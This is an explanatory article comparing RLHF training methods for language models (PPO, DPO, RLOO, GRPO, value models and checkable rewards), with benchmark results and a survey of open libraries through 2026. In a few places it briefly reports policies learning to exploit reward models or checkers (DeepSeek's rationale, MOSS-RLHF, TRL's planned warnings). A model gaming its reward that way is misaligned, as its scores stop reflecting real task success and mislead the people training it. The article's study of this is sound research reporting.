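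Removing the KL penalty on HH-RLHF lowered the reward only slightly, from 0.718 to 0.705, while raising its coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the reward to 0.629. Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which works like early stopping and may have made the penalty less necessary.

With these settings, PPO beat DPO in every direct comparison, though the margins varied widely. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Human judges preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29%. On CodeContests, with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%, and DPO solved none. The previous record on this test was 16.4%, set by DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode.

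A score of zero means that DPO had broken the model, which wrote meaningless fragments of code. Its preference pairs were correct and incorrect programs taken from the dataset, not written by the model. The learning rate was also twice the one that had worked for Zephyr. The result is a serious warning about using DPO on mismatched data, but it is a poor measure of how DPO performs when well tuned. In 2023, several papers on new methods had given PPO a similarly poor test.

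### Answers that appear in no preference pair

Xu and colleagues traced DPO's trouble to the way its loss ignores answers that appear in no pair. Take a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and never produces the third. The only preference pair says that the first is better than the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

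loss = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's. If β is 0.1, the loss is 0.49 both for a policy that gives a, b and the unseen third answer probabilities of 90%, 0.9% and 9.1%, and for one that gives them 10%, 0.1% and 89.9%. The loss reaches its minimum whenever b's probability is zero, even if the policy gives the third answer 90%. PPO could not arrive at such a policy, because the KL penalty on an answer that the reference model never produces is infinite.

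From this they prove that the policies that are optimal for PPO, under a reward model that fits the preference data, are only some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. The proof concerns which policies the losses allow, and gives little indication of which policy training will reach. Real language models also give every answer at least a tiny probability, so the penalty is never infinite.

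An experiment with eight prompts and eight possible answers showed the effect in actual training. DPO raised the probability of one answer that appeared in no preference pair from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some unseen answers too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

The most informative test used a dataset about safe answers and a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca's examples. After DPO, 55.4% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the DPO figure to 71.8%. The researchers then had the model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model, ran DPO on the new pairs and repeated the process. After four rounds, 99.9% of answers were safe, although they were less helpful than PPO's.

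Most of PPO's advantage in safety therefore came from learning on the policy's own newly generated answers, which methods without clipping or a value model can also do. But repeated rounds of DPO did not help with programming. On introductory APPS problems, the largest model scored 34.2% after them, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model.

### Reinforcement learning without a value model

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at Cohere kept the sampling and the reward model but dropped most of what distinguishes PPO. Researchers developed PPO for policies that start from random weights, where a single bad update can ruin training. A language model starts from pretraining and SFT, and at each step it gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. The team argued that this makes the model's updates steadier, so RLHF rarely has the instability that PPO's safeguards are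 meant to prevent.

They tested this with LLaMA 7B on Anthropic's data. The reward rose steadily as they raised λ from 0 to 1, which made training rely less on the value model's predictions. Turning off clipping did no harm. In ordinary runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, which fits MOSS-RLHF's finding that the clipping limit made little difference.

The simplest alternative is REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992. It treats the whole answer as one action and makes it more probable if its reward is above a baseline, such as the average reward so far. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) gets a better baseline by sampling k answers to each prompt and comparing each one with the average of the others:

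A_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) × (sum of the other answers' rewards)

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a close relative. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation credits it to *DeepSeekMath*, by Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It compares each answer with the average of the whole group, itself included, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

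GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and changes only how the advantage is calculated. If a model solves a math problem in one of four attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 |
| Second | 0 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 | −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
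| Fourth | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

(PyTorch's default formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and so advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.)

If two of the four answers were right, the advantages would be ±0.67 with leave-one-out and ±1 with GRPO. If all four were right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct first step in a wrong answer loses probability along with the later mistake. A good value model could allow the correct step and the mistake to get different advantages.

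Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the reference answers in the data:

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, four answers | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
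| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The PPO results look too low to be representative. With LLaMA 7B, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. In AlpacaFarm, PPO had made answers much longer. The following month, Hugging Face's reproduction got much better results on Reddit summaries with PPO and a Pythia model of the same size, although it used a different judge.

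The fourth row supports this doubt. Like PPO, that method learns its baseline with a network and gives each token its own advantage, but it sets λ to 1 and doesn't use clipping. It beat PPO by 20 points on LLaMA 7B, so a large part of PPO's deficit came from its settings. AlpacaFarm had already used a λ of 1.

Ahmadian and colleagues made a good case for leaving out the value model. RLOO beat every other kind of method on all three of their tests and needed only three models in memory. However, they did not study over-optimization, and they used GPT-4 as the judge for all of their win rates.

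### Rewards that a program can check

RLOO and GRPO still need a source of rewards. In 2023 that was nearly always a learned reward model, with its biases about length and formatting. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can check the result instead, as the test cases did in Xu and colleagues' coding experiments. A wrong answer then gets no reward, regardless of its length or formatting.

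*Tulu 3* made this a separate training stage in November 2024 and named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Allen Institute used PPO for this stage. The policy received a fixed reward if a program could verify that it had answered a mathematics problem correctly or followed an instruction, and nothing otherwise. The value model was initialized from a general reward model, much as OpenAI's was in InstructGPT.

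DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, made the approach famous and used GRPO instead of PPO. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its researchers explained that a policy may learn to exploit such a model in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model takes extra resources and complicates the process. Open projects had run into both problems in 2023 at a far smaller scale.

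The combination also removes two of PPO's four models, leaving the same two that DPO uses. Generation is still the slow part, because the model now has to write a group of answers for every prompt.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the open-source community "largely abandoned critics" (value models) after DeepSeek-R1. They say the reasons usually given are that critics take up memory, add complexity and produce unreliable value estimates.

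PPO still worked with checkable rewards, and in some ways more easily than before. Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), an open project, ran ordinary PPO directly on a base model, with γ and λ set to 1 and no KL penalty. It outscored DeepSeek's R1-Zero model of the same size in about a tenth of the training steps. MOSS-RLHF had called supervised fine-tuning indispensable and the KL penalty critical, but its policy was trained with a reward model that could be exploited. Open-Reasoner-Zero also found the value model useful because it gave low values to repetitive text, which helped discourage it.

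ByteDance researchers had more trouble with PPO on long chains of reasoning, and traced its collapse to the value model. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) summarises two causes. The value model starts out biased, which is the mismatch the MOSS-RLHF team had noticed in value models copied from reward models. The final reward also fades with distance, at a rate set by λ. When λ is 0.95, the reward has 0.6% of its weight a hundred tokens before the end and practically none a thousand tokens before.

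ByteDance's remedies were to train the value model before PPO began, as MOSS-RLHF had done, and to use a λ of 1 for the value model's own targets. Its later system, VAPO (2025), also adjusted the policy's λ to the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

where H is the number of tokens and α is a constant. With α at 1.5 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.9993. The estimate based on the full final reward then keeps about half of the weight at the first token, and this share stays roughly the same for longer answers. VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Without the advance training of the value model, it reached only 11.

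### What open libraries offer in 2026

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the announcement of a major release in March, describes a field that moved from PPO to DPO and then to GRPO-style methods with checkable rewards. It also compares TRL with eight other open tools. One of them, Tinker, provides only building blocks. These are the main methods in the rest:

| Library | PPO | GRPO or similar | DPO |
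|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenRLHF | yes | yes | yes |
| OAT | yes | yes | yes |
| veRL | yes | yes | no |
| PRIME-RL | no | yes | no |
| PipelineRL | no | yes | no |
| LLaMA-Factory | through TRL | no | yes |
| torchtune | yes | in development | yes |

PPO is still widely available, but it is no longer central to TRL, the library behind StackLLaMA. TRL's stable trainers now cover SFT, DPO, reward modelling, RLOO and GRPO. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marks the PPO trainer as experimental, so its interface can change without the guarantees that apply to the stable trainers. Hugging Face decides which methods to promote to stable by weighing how many people use them against the work of maintaining them, so the label reflects PPO's popularity and upkeep more than its results.

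### Value models return, with familiar problems

Some open teams brought value models back in 2026, mainly for agents, which are models that act over many steps. When a single attempt takes hundreds of steps, sampling a whole group of attempts for every task takes a lot of compute, and the group isn't complete until the slowest attempt finishes.

Wei and colleagues tested when a value model is worth the resources it uses, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same objective, so that only the advantage estimates differed. On mathematics problems, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, but had no lead with batches of 1,024 or more. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched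 GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. With the largest batches, GRPO matched PPO's score using 18% to 29% less compute.

Wei and colleagues trained these value models in advance and showed them the reference solution or the grading tests, which the policy never saw. Nobody gave value models these advantages in 2023. The terminal results also come from a single training run for each setting. The study still helps explain why earlier comparisons disagreed, because most used only one batch size.

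Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, sample one answer per prompt and compare its reward with a value model's estimate. Their method was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the method solved 29.8% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 27.0% when trained with an improved GRPO and 23.0% before training.

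Training collapse also recurred in these experiments, and value models were not the only cause. Plain GRPO, which has no value model, collapsed after about 160 steps, and VAPO in its published form also collapsed early in training. A stricter rule, which ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated it, stabilised GRPO. On BeyondAIME, a mathematics test, this rule raised GRPO's score from 54.8% to 70.8%, and the full method with a value model reached 74.8%. The rule uses the probabilities recorded during generation, and Hugging Face had found in 2024 that such probabilities did not match those computed in training.

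The value model needed as much care as it had in MOSS-RLHF. Hou and colleagues called starting with an untrained value model a major bottleneck and pretrained it on much more data. They also updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers, because its gradients were far larger than the policy's. *Li²SAO* (2026), which builds on this method, still treats the value model's poor initial calibration as its central challenge.

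Larger value models may not solve this. Shan and colleagues trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict whether a fixed policy would solve a problem. The models' errors were about the same at every size and varied sharply between random seeds. Shan and colleagues suggest that one pass through a network is too little computation for the task, and propose a value model that reasons in words before it gives a score.

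*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) is more favorable to ordinary value models. Its method keeps the value model's predictions within the range of possible rewards and trains them on actual outcomes. With one answer per prompt, it matched or beat group-based methods, and the paper concludes that a value model is not an inherent weakness. The evidence covers only mathematics and answers graded against written criteria, and the comparison leaves out the extra computation and memory that the value model needs.

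Checkable rewards have not made training curves much easier to trust. Hugging Face wrote in its March announcement that "training is still too often driven by vibes," with people watching the reward go up, reading a few samples and persuading themselves that the run is working. The company plans to have TRL warn users when a policy is collapsing or exploiting its checker.
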